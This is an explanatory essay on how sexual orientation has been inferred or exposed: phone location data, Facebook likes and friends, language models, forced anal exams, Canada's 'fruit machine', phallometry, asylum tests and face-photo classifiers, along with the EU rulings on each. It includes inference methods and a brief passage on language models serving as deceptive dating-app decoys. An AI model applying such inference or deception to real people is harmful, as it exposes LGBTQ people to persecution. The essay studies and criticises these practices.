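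Removing names does little to prevent this, because people's movements are distinctive. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of mobile phone data on 1.5 million people. Four points, each giving an approximate place and the hour, were enough to single out 95% of them. Somebody who knows where a colleague lives, works and goes on holiday may be able to pick out that colleague's records.

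The Pillar's match seems strong, but the data could show only that the phone had sent signals from Grindr in particular places, not what Burrill wrote or whom he met. The same method would be less reliable for identifying someone who lived and worked in the same places as their colleagues and rarely went anywhere else.

The Pillar targeted one senior official, Burrill, but the same method can be used on far more people. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that a group in Denver had spent at least $4 million on app data to identify priests who used gay dating apps, and had shared its findings with bishops. Burrill returned to parish work in 2022 and sued Grindr in 2024.

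Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, fined Grindr 65 million kroner, about 6.5 million euros, in December 2021 after a complaint by the Norwegian Consumer Council. Datatilsynet found that Grindr had given advertising companies users' locations, IP addresses, advertising identifiers, ages and genders, along with the fact that they used Grindr. It considered users' consent to this sharing invalid because they had to accept the whole privacy policy to use the app.

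Grindr argued that being on the app does not reveal a person's sexual orientation, and a straight person can indeed install it out of curiosity or by mistake. Datatilsynet replied that being a Grindr user strongly indicates that someone belongs to a sexual minority, and that the law protects such information. An appeals board upheld the fine in 2023, as did the Oslo District Court in 2024. The authority's approach fits the danger better, because an employer or police officer who sees the app on someone's phone is unlikely to wait for proof of that person's orientation before acting.

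### Guessing from friends and likes

Data can also point to someone's sexuality even if they have never used a gay dating app or visited a gay bar. People tend to have friends who resemble them in some way, so a list of someone's friends gives information about them even if they reveal nothing themselves.

Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested whether Facebook friendships could reveal a person's sexual orientation. Their paper, *Gaydar* (2009), analysed 2007 data from 4,080 profiles in the university's network. They predicted whether a man was gay from the share of his friends who said on Facebook that they were gay. Gay men had proportionally more openly gay friends than straight men did. The method worked much less well for women and for bisexual men.

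According to the Boston Globe, the analysis compared 1,544 men who described themselves as straight with only 33 who described themselves as gay. The students then applied their program to 947 men who had not stated their orientation. They personally knew ten men in the network who were gay but had not said so on Facebook, and the program classified all ten as gay. A program that classified everyone as gay would also have got all ten right. To learn how often the program misclassified straight men who had left the field blank, the students would have needed to know the orientation of some of those men too.

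*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, used a much larger sample of 58,466 American volunteers who had given a Facebook app access to their profiles and "likes" (the pages and products they had publicly endorsed). The average volunteer had about 170 likes. The researchers reduced the table of people and likes to 100 underlying patterns, then trained a classifier on some volunteers and tested it on the others.

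The classifier reached an AUC of 0.88 in telling gay men from straight men and 0.75 in telling lesbians from straight women. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked openly gay pages such as "Gay Marriage", so few of its clues were explicit. Liking the musical *Wicked* was evidence that a man was gay, and liking the rap group Wu-Tang Clan was evidence that he was straight. Each like is weak evidence on its own, but a classifier can combine a hundred of them to make a stronger prediction.

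Journalists often described the result for men as 88% accuracy, mistaking an AUC for the share of correct answers. Only 4.3% of the men in this sample were gay, so a threshold low enough to identify most of them would flag more straight men than gay men.

A stricter threshold changes this a lot. Suppose that 430 of 10,000 men like these are gay, and that the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of the straight men would still catch about a quarter of the gay men. The list would then contain roughly 110 gay men and 95 straight men. A police force that did not mind missing most gay men could find some by investigating everyone on the list.

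The study's labels were also weaker than its sample size suggests. Kosinski and his colleagues counted a man as gay if his profile listed him as interested only in men. A gay man who left the field blank was left out of the test, and one who wrote "women" to satisfy his family counted as straight. These are the men a prediction could expose, and their likes may differ from those of men who are out.

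Both studies describe Facebook as it was before 2015, when the company stopped letting outside apps collect most data about users' friends. A student project could not easily repeat this work today, but Facebook still has the data. In *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021) say some early attempts to predict sexual orientation were flawed, but they expect that programs using people's recorded interests and interactions could become accurate. They point out that advertisers already have a commercial reason to map queer people's interests.

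### What friends give away

A made-up example shows how friends can expose somebody who discloses nothing. Suppose 5% of men are gay, that 10% of a gay man's friends say online that they are gay and that 2% of a straight man's friends do. Tom has ten friends and has never mentioned his sexuality. If none of his friends says he is gay, the chance that Tom is gay is about 2%. If one does, it rises to 11%, and if two do, to 40%. (The calculation treats the friends as independent, which real friends are not.)

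Tom did nothing in any of these cases. He could hide his friends list, but if his friends leave their lists visible, anyone can use theirs to rebuild part of his. Dropping his gay friends would protect him better, but it would be an obvious loss.

Emre Sarigöl, David Garcia and Frank Schweitzer tested the idea in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014), using more than three million accounts from one social network. They found that sexual orientation became easier to predict as more users disclosed theirs, and that people with larger and more uniform circles of friends were at greater risk. Their method could also work for people who had never joined, because members often upload their contacts' phone numbers and email addresses. The researchers did not show that any company had built such profiles of non-members.

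This risk is not a reason for friends to stay in the closet. Openly gay people have done a great deal to make others safer, as former CIA officers found when blackmail lost its force. The risk depends on who can collect and combine thousands of disclosures, and a friend who comes out to the people he knows doesn't control that.

### What language models assume

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can infer personal details from what people write as well as from their likes or friendships. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave models the comments of 520 users of the discussion site Reddit and asked for details such as each user's location, income, age and relationship status. OpenAI's GPT-4 got about 85% of them right on its first guess. The researchers did not test sexual orientation, but people reveal it in similar ways, for instance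 by mentioning a boyfriend or a street with gay bars.

In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) tested which traits four models assign to people when given very little information. They prompted the models to write profiles of invented people, including each person's politics, religion and sexual orientation. Some prompts gave only a name that suggested a gender, ethnicity or age group, while others stated the group directly.

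Given only a name, all four models described most of the people as LGBTQ. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini did so for 93% of 500 profiles with men's names and 89% of 500 with women's names. Gallup found that about 9% of American adults identified as LGBTQ in 2024. Three of the models mostly described men as homosexual and women as bisexual, which is itself a stereotype. Prompts that stated the group could give very different results, as these figures for gpt-4o-mini show.

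| Group | LGBTQ, prompt with a name only | LGBTQ, prompt stating the group |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 93% | 82% |
| Women | 89% | 100% |
| White people | 82% | 46% |
| Baby Boomers | 82% | 2% |
| Millennials | 90% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues suggest two causes. Writers tend to mention someone's sexuality mainly when the person is not straight, so gay and bisexual people are over-represented wherever the training text mentions orientation. The people who rated the models' answers during training may also have preferred profiles that included minorities. Asking for a sexual orientation may have made the models treat it as a notable detail.

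The models were inventing characters, so the study does not show that they would infer that a real user called James is probably gay. It also used models that companies have since replaced, and most groups had only 50 profiles. The danger is that someone might use a model to fill gaps in real records. If a marketing company asked a model to complete the empty "sexual orientation" field for 10,000 customers, and the model behaved as gpt-4o-mini did with men's names, it would label about 9,300 of them LGBTQ. Anyone who later obtained the file might not know that the labels were invented.

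Language models could also do the decoy's work. When Tomasev and colleagues wrote in 2021, the chatbots that tricked people on dating apps followed scripts, and a longer conversation usually exposed them. They warned that stronger models would adapt to the other person's style, and current models do this easily. A model could run thousands of conversations in an evening, far more than an Egyptian officer with a fake profile can.

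### How EU law treats a guess

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "data concerning a natural person's sex life or sexual orientation". A company generally needs the person's explicit consent to use such data, unless another specific exception applies, such as the person having plainly made the information public. The regulation does not specify whether a guess about someone's sex life or orientation counts as such data, but the EU's Court of Justice has largely settled the question in three cases.

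The first case came from Lithuania, where the head of a publicly funded organisation refused to file a declaration of interests that an ethics commission would have published online. The declaration had to name the official's partner. In 2022 the Court ruled that publishing such a name counts as processing sensitive data, because readers could work out the official's sexual orientation from it.

A year later, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court held that the restriction applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to learn anything sensitive. A company that labels a straight man as gay therefore can't defend itself by arguing that the label was wrong. This makes sense because an employer or relative may act on the label anyway.

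Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, brought the third case. He had received Facebook advertisements aimed at gay people, and an analysis he commissioned found that his friends list revealed his homosexuality, much as Jernigan and Mistree would have predicted. Schrems had mentioned being gay at a public event, but the Court decided in 2024 that this did not allow Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation, gathered from outside websites and apps, to show him personalised advertisements.

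Under these rulings, the law covers a very large amount of data. If a like for *Wicked* helps a classifier predict that a man is gay, every record of theatre tickets might count as sensitive too, and a theatre could hardly sell tickets if it needed explicit consent for each one. The Court has not set a clear limit, but one workable reading would treat data as sensitive when it clearly points to a person's orientation, as a partner's name or a Grindr account does, or when somebody uses it to predict that orientation.

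The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data. The AI Act's ban on inferring sexual orientation applies only to biometric data, so it would cover a classifier that used faces but not one that used likes or friends. A separate EU directive allows police to process data on sexual orientation only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

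EU data protection law doesn't help someone in Cairo whose phone has been taken by an officer, and even within the EU it is hard to apply to what friends disclose. The General Data Protection Regulation exempts purely personal activity, so a woman who saves her friend's number under "Anna (Julia's girlfriend)" doesn't violate it. If she lets an app copy her contacts, the app's company receives information about Anna's and Julia's sexuality, and the exemption doesn't cover the company. The woman can't consent for either of them, and the company may have no way to ask them without first using the data it wasn't supposed to have.

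## Medical and mechanical tests for homosexuality

Doctors and psychologists have also looked for signs of homosexuality in the body. A reliable sign would let officials identify someone who had no police record, stayed away from gay bars and left no written evidence. Nobody has found a sign that reliably identifies an unwilling person, though some tests did detect real average differences between groups.

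### Tardieu's signs and forced anal examinations

Tactical Tech's essay on the classification of homosexuality describes how doctors in nineteenth-century France studied people accused of sexual crimes. The most influential was Ambroise Tardieu, a forensic doctor in Paris. His *Étude médico-légale sur les attentats aux moeurs* (1857) drew on 632 cases involving females, mostly children, and 302 involving males. Tardieu claimed that doctors could identify men who had sex with men by physical signs. A man who had been penetrated supposedly had a funnel-shaped anus, a slack sphincter and smoothed-out folds of skin, while a man who penetrated others supposedly had a thin or tapering penis. The fourth edition, in 1862, added a picture of an anus with the supposed signs.

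Tardieu mostly examined men sent by the police or courts, so he usually knew the accusation beforehand. He had no comparison group of other men the same age, and no examiner who did not know which men were accused, so he could not tell whether a slack sphincter was more common among the accused. Paul Brouardel, who succeeded him as professor of forensic medicine in Paris, published a critique of the signs in 1880, but doctors in other countries went on using them.

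Some police and prosecutors still have doctors perform forced anal examinations to look for evidence of homosexual sex. The doctor makes the suspect undress and bend over, inspects the anus and often inserts fingers or an object to judge how tight the sphincter is. Tightness varies widely between people, and constipation, illness, age and fear all affect it. In 2016 the Independent Forensic Expert Group, an international group of forensic specialists, concluded that these examinations cannot show whether someone has had consensual anal sex and may amount to torture. In 2017 the World Medical Association called on doctors to stop performing them.

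Tardieu's idea about the sphincter had some basis. In the 1990s, small studies using pressure sensors found a lower average resting pressure in men who had receptive anal sex. But an average difference between two small groups is weak evidence about any one man, and a doctor examining a frightened prisoner with a finger is less reliable than a sensor used on a volunteer. Even a perfect examination could not determine sexual orientation, because many gay men never have anal sex and some straight people do.

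Officials have also disregarded results that favour the suspect. Egyptian forensic doctors have reported finding no signs, then added that sex between consenting adults who use lubricant may leave none. The test could therefore incriminate a man but not clear him. Tunisian judges have treated refusing the examination as evidence of guilt, which makes any consent to it nearly meaningless.

In 2016 Human Rights Watch reported forced anal examinations in Cameroon, Egypt, Kenya, Lebanon, Tunisia, Turkmenistan, Uganda and Zambia. Tunisia's government accepted a United Nations recommendation in 2017 to end the examinations, but courts there continued to order them. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled them unlawful in 2018. Ugandan rights groups have reported many more examinations since the country passed a harsher law against homosexuality in 2023.

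During the Second World War, American military doctors tested the gag reflex as a sign of homosexuality. At an induction station in 1942, a doctor noticed that homosexual men often did not gag during a routine examination. According to an abstract reprinted by Discover, doctors then tested 1,404 patients at a military psychiatric hospital in 1944 by moving a tongue depressor around each man's throat. They reported that the reflex was missing in men who practised fellatio.

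These men were psychiatric patients, so they were a poor guide to ordinary recruits. Doctors have since found no gag reflex in more than a third of healthy people. If 5% of recruits were homosexual and all of them lacked the reflex, fewer than one in seven of the recruits without it would be homosexual.

### Canada's "fruit machine"

By 1960 the Canadian police were identifying homosexual public servants through interviews and informers, which took a lot of work. *The Fruit Machine*, an internal government memo (Close, 1980), reports that the RCMP commissioner, C.W. Harvison, suggested that experts look into tests instead. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker approved the research in June 1961. The LGBT Purge Fund's *Historical Document Highlights* recounts that in the autumn of that year Frank Robert Wake, a psychologist at Carleton University in Ottawa, toured the FBI, the CIA and the National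 Security Agency with a government official.

Wake reviewed the available methods in his *Report on Special Project* of 1962 and ranked them roughly by promise.

| Method | What the tester recorded | Wake's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Polygraph, or "lie detector" | Pulse, breathing and the skin's electrical resistance during questioning | Useful only with intense personal questions |
| Pupil response | Size of the pupil while looking at pictures | "Most promising" |
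| Attention span | Time spent looking at each of two pictures | Easy for an alert person to beat |
| Palm sweat | Colour of moisture-sensitive crystals held in the hand | Quick and probably cheap |
| Inkblots and word association | Answers to ambiguous images or single words | Unproven, but worth more research |
| Masculinity–femininity tests | Answers about jobs, hobbies and feelings | Disappointing and easy to see through |

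Wake was more sceptical of such tests than the machine's later reputation suggests. He wrote that homosexuals varied as much in personality as heterosexuals did, and that no test or set of tests had been shown to detect a high percentage of them. Polygraph operators told him they could often have done as well with a blank chart, because people gave themselves away by pausing and fidgeting. He also pointed out that a man raised to consider homosexuality the worst possible sin might react strongly to the word every time without being homosexual.

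Wake's own suggestions could be fairly crude. He drew up a list of 147 words for a word-association test, mixing neutral words such as "table" with words he thought had a homosexual meaning, among them "bagpipe", "velvet" and "restaurant". He expected a homosexual to respond differently to the latter, or to sweat more on hearing them. He also cited, with apparent approval, another author's claim that any man who bleached his hair was almost certainly homosexual.

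There was already good evidence against the projective tests on Wake's list, in which people interpret ambiguous images. In the 1950s the American psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave such tests to 30 homosexual and 30 heterosexual men, matched for age, IQ and education. According to Florida Tech, independent experts then read the results without knowing each man's orientation, and could not tell the two groups apart better than chance. Wake cited Hooker's work several times, but he still thought projective tests deserved more research because clinicians remained hopeful about them.

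### The pupil experiment

Eckhard Hess and James Polt developed the pupil method at the University of Chicago. Their volunteers looked into a box at a grey slide with numbered dots and then at a picture. The five pictures were a mother and child, a landscape, some animals, a Greek athlete and a nearly naked woman from *Playboy*. Each picture appeared for ten seconds while a film camera photographed the volunteer's pupil every half second. As a group, women's pupils widened at the athlete and the mother and child and narrowed at the *Playboy* picture, while men's did roughly the opposite.

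Hess's student Allan Seltzer told Wake that he had used the apparatus to compare homosexual and heterosexual men of college level. He showed them slides from physique magazines, some close to pornographic, along with good paintings and an altered picture of Christ on the cross. The combined results separated the groups, though no single picture did. One homosexual volunteer said he had done his best to fool the machine and knew he had failed. Wake was impressed that people apparently couldn't control the response and didn't have to know what the test was for. He thought the test could detect even "homosexual potentiality", so it might flag someone who had never had sex with a person of the same sex and perhaps never would.

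In 1965, Hess, Seltzer and a colleague published a pilot study of five heterosexual and five homosexual men. The pupils of all five heterosexual men responded more to pictures of women, and those of four of the five homosexual men responded more to pictures of men. The result was encouraging for a pilot study, but the sample was far too small to justify testing job applicants.

Brightness was a serious problem because pupils respond mainly to light. They can shrink from about eight millimetres across in the dark to two in bright light, while an interesting picture usually changes them by a fraction of a millimetre. If the photographs of men were paler than those of women, everybody's pupils would narrow at the men, and a tester could mistake this for a lack of interest. The grey slide gave a baseline but did not remove the problem. Matching the average brightness of the pictures helps, but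 the pupil also responds to the brightness of the part a person is looking at. Wake listed several difficulties with the method, including dark eyes, glasses and large changes when someone saw the pictures a second time, but did not mention brightness.

Wake proposed to test 15 men and 15 women he called "normal", and 15 homosexual men and 15 homosexual women. They would look at pictures of both sexes while instruments recorded their pupils, sweat and pulse. The testers would tell the subjects to expect an exam afterwards on memory and general knowledge. Once the researchers had found the typical pattern for each group, the RCMP would send more people without saying who was homosexual, and the researchers would try to work it out.

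That second stage was the best part of the plan, because a classifier can do well on the people used to build it and fail on everyone else, and only a test on new people can show whether it does. But the police would still have supplied the labels, and as in the study of Facebook likes, a gay man who hid his sexuality could have been counted as "normal". Kinsman points out that the design also had no place for bisexual people.

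### Why the project failed

The RCMP was supposed to supply all the subjects. In January 1963 it told the government that it was approaching homosexual men it knew in Ottawa but did not know how many would volunteer. It had no contacts among lesbians. It also had doubts about asking "normal" women to take part and suggested that other departments find them. RCMP officers did not want to be "normal" subjects in case the machine classified them as homosexual, and they are said to have nicknamed it the "fruit machine", after a slang word for a gay man.

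When Lieutenant-Commander J.C. Lawless, who worked on the project full-time, wrote the National Defence Medical Centre's *Report on a Special Project* in February 1964, his team had given personality tests to 64 "normal" subjects but was still waiting for much of the pupil apparatus. In the finished set-up, a camera hung from pulleys above the subject's chair and pointed at the pupils, with a projector and a screen in a black box in front, according to York University's *Documents obtained under the Freedom of Information*. The team had to adjust it for each person's height and the distance between their eyes.

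In September 1964, officials agreed to draw homosexual subjects, for the time being, from military personnel who were being discharged, according to an RCMP letter (1964). This provided subjects, but a man who has just lost his career has good reason to sweat and have a fast pulse in a military laboratory. If the comparison group consisted of civil servants with secure jobs, the instruments might have separated frightened men from relaxed ones, whatever their sexuality.

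The project continued after the mid-1960s, when Close thought it had petered out, and after 1967, when Kinsman says it ended. In March 1969 the psychologist Dalbir Bindra evaluated it and recommended dropping the pupil and other bodily measurements. Lawless answered him on 6 May, defending the project in the National Defence Medical Centre's *Critique of Evaluation Report of Special Project, NDMC* (1969), and Wake (1969) sent his own reply to the surgeon general the same day. The last reports listed by the LGBT Purge Fund are also from May 1969. The Defence Research Board eventually cut off the project's funding.

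Lawless insisted that the pupil measurements were succeeding. He also mentioned 30 items that distinguished the two groups, many of them bodily responses, but did not say how many the laboratory had tested. If it had compared the groups on 600 measures, chance alone would have produced about 30 differences at the usual 5% significance threshold. He admitted that staff still measured every pupil by hand because an automatic system was too expensive, and that they could not score enough data to make a computer analysis worthwhile.

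Bindra had suggested asking applicants whether they had homosexual tendencies and how the risk of blackmail could be reduced. Lawless called this "incredibly naive", and he was probably right that few applicants would have admitted anything. But asking about blackmail addressed the stated security problem, which measuring pupils could not do.

Close found no evidence that the machine ever got beyond the experimental stage, so it probably cost nobody a job directly.

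Later studies with better control of brightness gave the basic idea more support. They found that men's pupils do, on average, widen more when they see the sex they say they are attracted to. The pattern is weaker in women. The volunteers in these studies had no reason to lie about their orientation, but the people a security officer tested would.

### Phallometry

Kurt Freund, a psychiatrist in Prague, developed a more direct measurement in the 1950s. The Czechoslovak army wanted to check conscripts who said they were homosexual, since some might be lying to avoid military service. Freund placed a sealed glass cylinder over the man's penis and showed him pictures of naked men, women and children. Any swelling displaced air in the cylinder, and an instrument recorded the change in volume. Freund then compared the responses to each kind of picture. The method is called phallometry. Later versions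 often use a thin gauge around the penis to measure its circumference.

Phallometry has the best evidence of any test in this section. In Freund's trials it separated most homosexual men from most heterosexual men, and later studies found that men's genital responses usually match the orientation they report. Genital measurement works badly for women, who tend to respond similarly to pictures of either sex. Phallometry also can't classify men who hardly respond to anything, which is common when men are measured in a laboratory.

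Men can influence the result by looking away, thinking about something else or imagining a different partner. Freund knew that some could fake a response. This mattered for the army because a heterosexual conscript who wanted to go home had a strong reason to fake one, while a nervous gay conscript might show no response and appear to be lying.

Freund also tried to make homosexual men heterosexual by giving them drugs that caused nausea while they looked at pictures of men. Some of these men had come to him through courts or relatives. He followed them up and found that the treatment had largely failed. He argued for decriminalising homosexuality, and Czechoslovakia did so in 1961. He moved to Canada after the Soviet invasion of 1968. His test for homosexuality is now better known as a way of assessing sexual interest in children.

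### Testing people who ask for asylum

The Czech authorities later used phallometry on a small number of men who sought asylum because they were gay. The practice drew wide attention after a German court stopped the transfer of a gay Iranian man to the Czech Republic in 2009, partly because he might face the test there. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency criticised the practice in 2010. The Czech interior ministry replied that it had tested fewer than ten people, all with their written consent.

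Canadian officials tested people to find those who were hiding their homosexuality, whereas an asylum official would use a test to check whether someone who claims to be gay is telling the truth. Suppose that 80 of 100 men who make this claim are gay, and that a test correctly classifies 85% of gay men and 85% of straight men. Twelve gay men and 17 straight men would fail, so about 41% of those who failed would be gay. The government might send those 12 men back to countries where they could be imprisoned or killed.

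An applicant's consent also means little here, because he may seem to be hiding something if he refuses, and he cannot easily walk away from the official who decides whether he can stay.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in December 2014, in *A, B and C*. Three men had sought asylum in the Netherlands, and the authorities did not believe they were gay. One had offered to take a test or perform a sexual act to prove it. Another had submitted a film of himself having sex with a man.

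The Court accepted that officials may question an applicant about his orientation and do not have to take his word for it. But it ruled that they may not ask for details of his sexual practices, base their decision only on stereotypes about gay people, or disbelieve him merely because he did not mention his sexuality at the first opportunity. They also may not accept tests, sexual acts or intimate films as evidence, even if the applicant offers them. The judges considered that such evidence violated human dignity and did not necessarily prove anything. They also worried that if officials accepted it from one applicant, others would in effect have to provide it.

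This left open whether psychologists could use tests that did not involve undressing. A Nigerian man known as F applied for asylum in Hungary in April 2015. Officials found no fundamental contradictions in his account but rejected his application because a psychologist could not confirm that he was gay. The psychologist had asked him to draw a person in the rain and given him the Rorschach inkblot and Szondi tests.

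In the Szondi test, people choose the faces they like and dislike most from sets of photographs of psychiatric patients. Léopold Szondi, who devised it in the 1930s, sorted the patients into eight types, one of which was "homosexual". In 2015 a European government was still judging a man's sexuality partly by his reactions to these photographs. The inkblots were no better, since Hooker's experts had failed to identify gay men from their answers to such tests in the 1950s.

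In January 2018 the Court ruled in *F* that authorities may not use projective personality tests to decide whether an asylum seeker's stated orientation is real. It called the tests' intrusion into private life disproportionate and doubted that an applicant in F's position could freely consent to them. Officials may still ask for an expert's report, but the expert must use methods that the scientific community considers reliable, and officials may not base their decision on the report alone.

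The rulings bind only EU countries, and they leave officials to judge whether an applicant's story is believable. An official may judge badly, for instance by expecting a gay man from Nigeria to describe his feelings as a gay man from Amsterdam would. But an applicant can correct a misunderstanding in an interview or challenge it on appeal, which is much harder to do with an inkblot test score.

### Who provided the labels

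Most of these tests began with people already known to the police, the army or doctors. Tardieu examined suspects, the gag-reflex study used psychiatric patients, and the fruit machine relied on men known to the police or losing their military careers. Like a classifier trained on the German police files, a test built on such groups can detect whatever else sets them apart, such as stress or illness. Hooker avoided much of this problem by recruiting gay men through a gay organisation and excluding men in therapy, and her study did not find the supposed difference.

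A useful trial would also need people who are trying to fool the tester. Wake wrote in 1962 that polygraph users should have run such a trial before trusting their machine, comparing homosexuals determined to beat it with a control group of heterosexuals. He called this "not a difficult piece of research".

A more accurate test would not necessarily have protected anyone from the officials who used it. Egyptian prosecutors could pursue a man even after an examination found nothing, and Canadian departments dismissed people while the government's test was still unfinished. A more accurate test wrongly identifies fewer straight people as gay, but it also exposes more of the gay people whom the police or an employer wants to punish.

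## Predicting sexual orientation from photographs of faces

Canada's fruit machine needed a person to sit in a chair while a camera filmed their pupils, but a test that worked on ordinary photographs would not need the person's cooperation, and many people have already put their photographs online. In September 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University posted a paper reporting that software could tell gay people from straight people by their faces better than human judges could. MIT Technology Review's *Facial recognition is getting incredibly powerful and ever more controversial* (2017) covered the paper within days. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published the final version in 2018. Kosinski had also led the 2013 study of Facebook likes.

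### How the study worked

Wang and Kosinski collected photographs from public profiles on an American dating website and labeled users gay or straight by the gender of the partners they said they were looking for. They kept only white users aged 18 to 40. They used a commercial program, Face++, to find the face in each picture, and threw out pictures in which the face was partly hidden, too small or turned away from the camera. After balancing the groups, they had 35,326 photographs of 14,776 people, half of them gay.

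They then ran each photograph through VGG-Face, a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities. It turns a face into 4,096 numbers, which should be similar for two pictures of the same person. No single number has an obvious meaning such as "wide jaw". Wang and Kosinski did not retrain the network. They compressed the 4,096 numbers to 500 and used those in a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in statistics. It multiplies each number *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

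*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₅₀₀*x*₅₀₀))

Fitting the model means finding the weights that best reproduce the labels. The researchers divided the sample into 20 parts, fitted the model on 19 of them and scored the people in the twentieth. They repeated this until every person had a score from a model fitted without that person's data. If a person had several photographs, the researchers averaged the scores. For comparison, human judges looked at the same kind of photographs in pairs, one of a gay person and one of a straight person, and guessed which was which.

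| AUC | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges, one photograph | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Classifier, one photograph | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Classifier, five photographs | 0.91 | 0.83 |

As with the Facebook study, many readers mistook the highest AUC for the share of men whom the software labels correctly. It is the share of pairs of one gay man and one straight man in which the software gives the gay man the higher score, and police would not normally have pairs in which they knew that exactly one man was gay. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.91 means that a suitable threshold would label about 83% of each group correctly. With only one photograph of each man, the figure falls to about 73%.

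Kosinski and Wang's *Author Note*, a long reply to critics last updated in 2022, explains AUC correctly in one place but elsewhere calls the result "an accuracy of 91%" and compares it with labelling everybody straight. It also compares the classifier with mammograms. A biopsy can usually settle whether a woman with a suspicious mammogram has cancer, but no further test could clear a man whom the classifier flags.

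The comparison with human judges was also a little unfair. The classifier had learned from thousands of labelled photographs from the same website, while the judges had only their existing ideas to go on. Researchers had already disputed how well people can judge sexual orientation from faces. *Evidence for the absence of stimulus quality differences in tests* counts roughly 22 articles since 2007 in which people guessed better than chance from photographs of faces or parts of faces. The article is a reply to William Cox and colleagues, who suspected that differences in photo quality explained such results.

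### Who was in the sample

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at the same university, called the study "deeply flawed and dystopian", largely because it included only white people and classified them only as gay or straight. Kosinski and Wang reply that leaving people out of a study does not invalidate its result about the people it included. That is true, but anyone using the software in practice would also have to decide how to handle photographs of bisexual people, who make up more than half of the Americans who identify as LGBTQ, according to Gallup.

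The labels also share a weakness with those in the Facebook study, because a gay man who was hiding his sexuality was either missing from the data or counted as straight. The paper argues that dating-site users have little reason to lie, and that correcting any wrong labels would probably improve the results. Perhaps it would, but the study cannot show how well the classifier works on people who are hiding their sexuality.

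Wang and Kosinski also tried the classifier on photographs from Facebook, in case dating photographs were unusually revealing. It picked out the gay man in 74% of pairs. They could not reliably identify straight men on Facebook, so they compared gay men from Facebook with straight men from the dating site. The *Author Note* calls the accuracy comparable, though 74% is noticeably lower than the dating-site results. The test also does not show how many straight Facebook users the classifier would flag.

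### Glasses, beards and camera angles

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell published the best-known critique, *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell worked on machine learning at Google, and Todorov was a psychologist who studied how people judge faces. They began with the average faces that Wang and Kosinski had printed. The average straight woman wore eyeshadow and the average lesbian did not. The average lesbian and the average gay man both showed traces of glasses, and the average straight man had more facial hair and darker skin than the average gay man.

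The three critics then asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions, including "Do you wear eyeshadow?" and "Do you have a beard?" The answers matched the pictures fairly well. For instance, straight men were more likely to work outdoors, which could explain their darker skin in the pictures. Answers to eight of the questions distinguished lesbians from straight women with an AUC of 0.70, almost the same as the classifier's 0.71 from a photograph.

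Wang and Kosinski had built a second classifier that used only the positions of points around the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, and it also did well. The outline of the face alone gave an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women, and people cannot easily change the shape of their jaws. The critics replied that the camera angle can change how that shape appears. A picture taken from below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller. The *Author Note* lists almost exactly these features as typical of straight men, who had larger jaws, shorter noses and smaller foreheads than gay men. If straight men tended to hold their phones lower, the classifier could have been detecting the camera angle rather than a difference in their faces.

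The survey shows that grooming differs between the groups and that these differences reveal a lot about which group a person belongs to. It cannot show which differences the classifier used, because the critics did not run it. Two later researchers built their own classifiers and tested some of these explanations.

### Two replications

The first replication was by Leuner (2018), a master's student at the University of Pretoria. *A Replication Study*, which appeared online in 2019, used 20,910 photographs from three dating sites, with no restriction on race or country. The classifiers again beat chance, but they did better on women than on men, the reverse of the original result.

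Leuner also reduced each face to a grid of five by five coloured squares, in which no eyes, nose or jaw are visible. A classifier that used only these 25 squares reached an AUC of 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, and one that used the measured shape of the face reached 0.62 and 0.72. The squares, which included some of the background, therefore predicted orientation as well as the shape of the face did. When Leuner blurred the whole picture to a single colour, the result was barely better than chance.

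Some of the critics' explanations accounted for little of the accuracy on their own. When Leuner balanced the men so that half of each group had facial hair, the AUC fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. Balancing glasses had the same effect. The angle of the head was only weakly related to sexual orientation. The strongest correlation was 0.16, for men tilting their heads to one side. For the up-and-down angle that the critics had emphasised, the correlation was 0.10 for women and 0.03 for men. Leuner tested each angle separately and had already discarded photographs with extreme angles, so several small effects could still add up.

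The three critics had also each photographed themselves twice, in a "straight" style and a "gay" one, changing their glasses, make-up or stubble and the height of the camera. All three of Leuner's classifiers gave both pictures of each person the same label. This mildly supports the original study, but the sample was only three people.

A more serious weakness of Leuner's sample is that the photographs of gay and straight people mostly came from different sites. All the straight people came from one general dating site. About 90% of the photographs of gay men that Leuner downloaded came from a site for gay men, and about 93% of those of gay women came from a site for gay women. If the sites compressed or resized pictures differently, a classifier could score well partly by learning which site a picture came from. Leuner mentions compression as a possible reason why the blurred pictures worked.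 The tables also list 4,738 gay men but only 4,666 photographs of them, so at least one of the counts must be wrong.

*Where Do We Come From?*, a 2022 Northwestern University dissertation by Dawei Wang (not the Yilun Wang of the original study), avoided the problem of different sites by taking its photographs from a single American one. The 31,762 photographs were of white men and women, with equal numbers of gay and straight people matched on age and number of pictures.

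Dawei Wang first used Face++ to measure 12 things a person can vary from one photograph to the next, such as smiling, wearing glasses and turning the head. Predicting sexual orientation from these alone gave an AUC of 0.61 for women and 0.55 for men. Lesbians smiled less in their pictures than straight women, and gay people of both sexes wore glasses more often.

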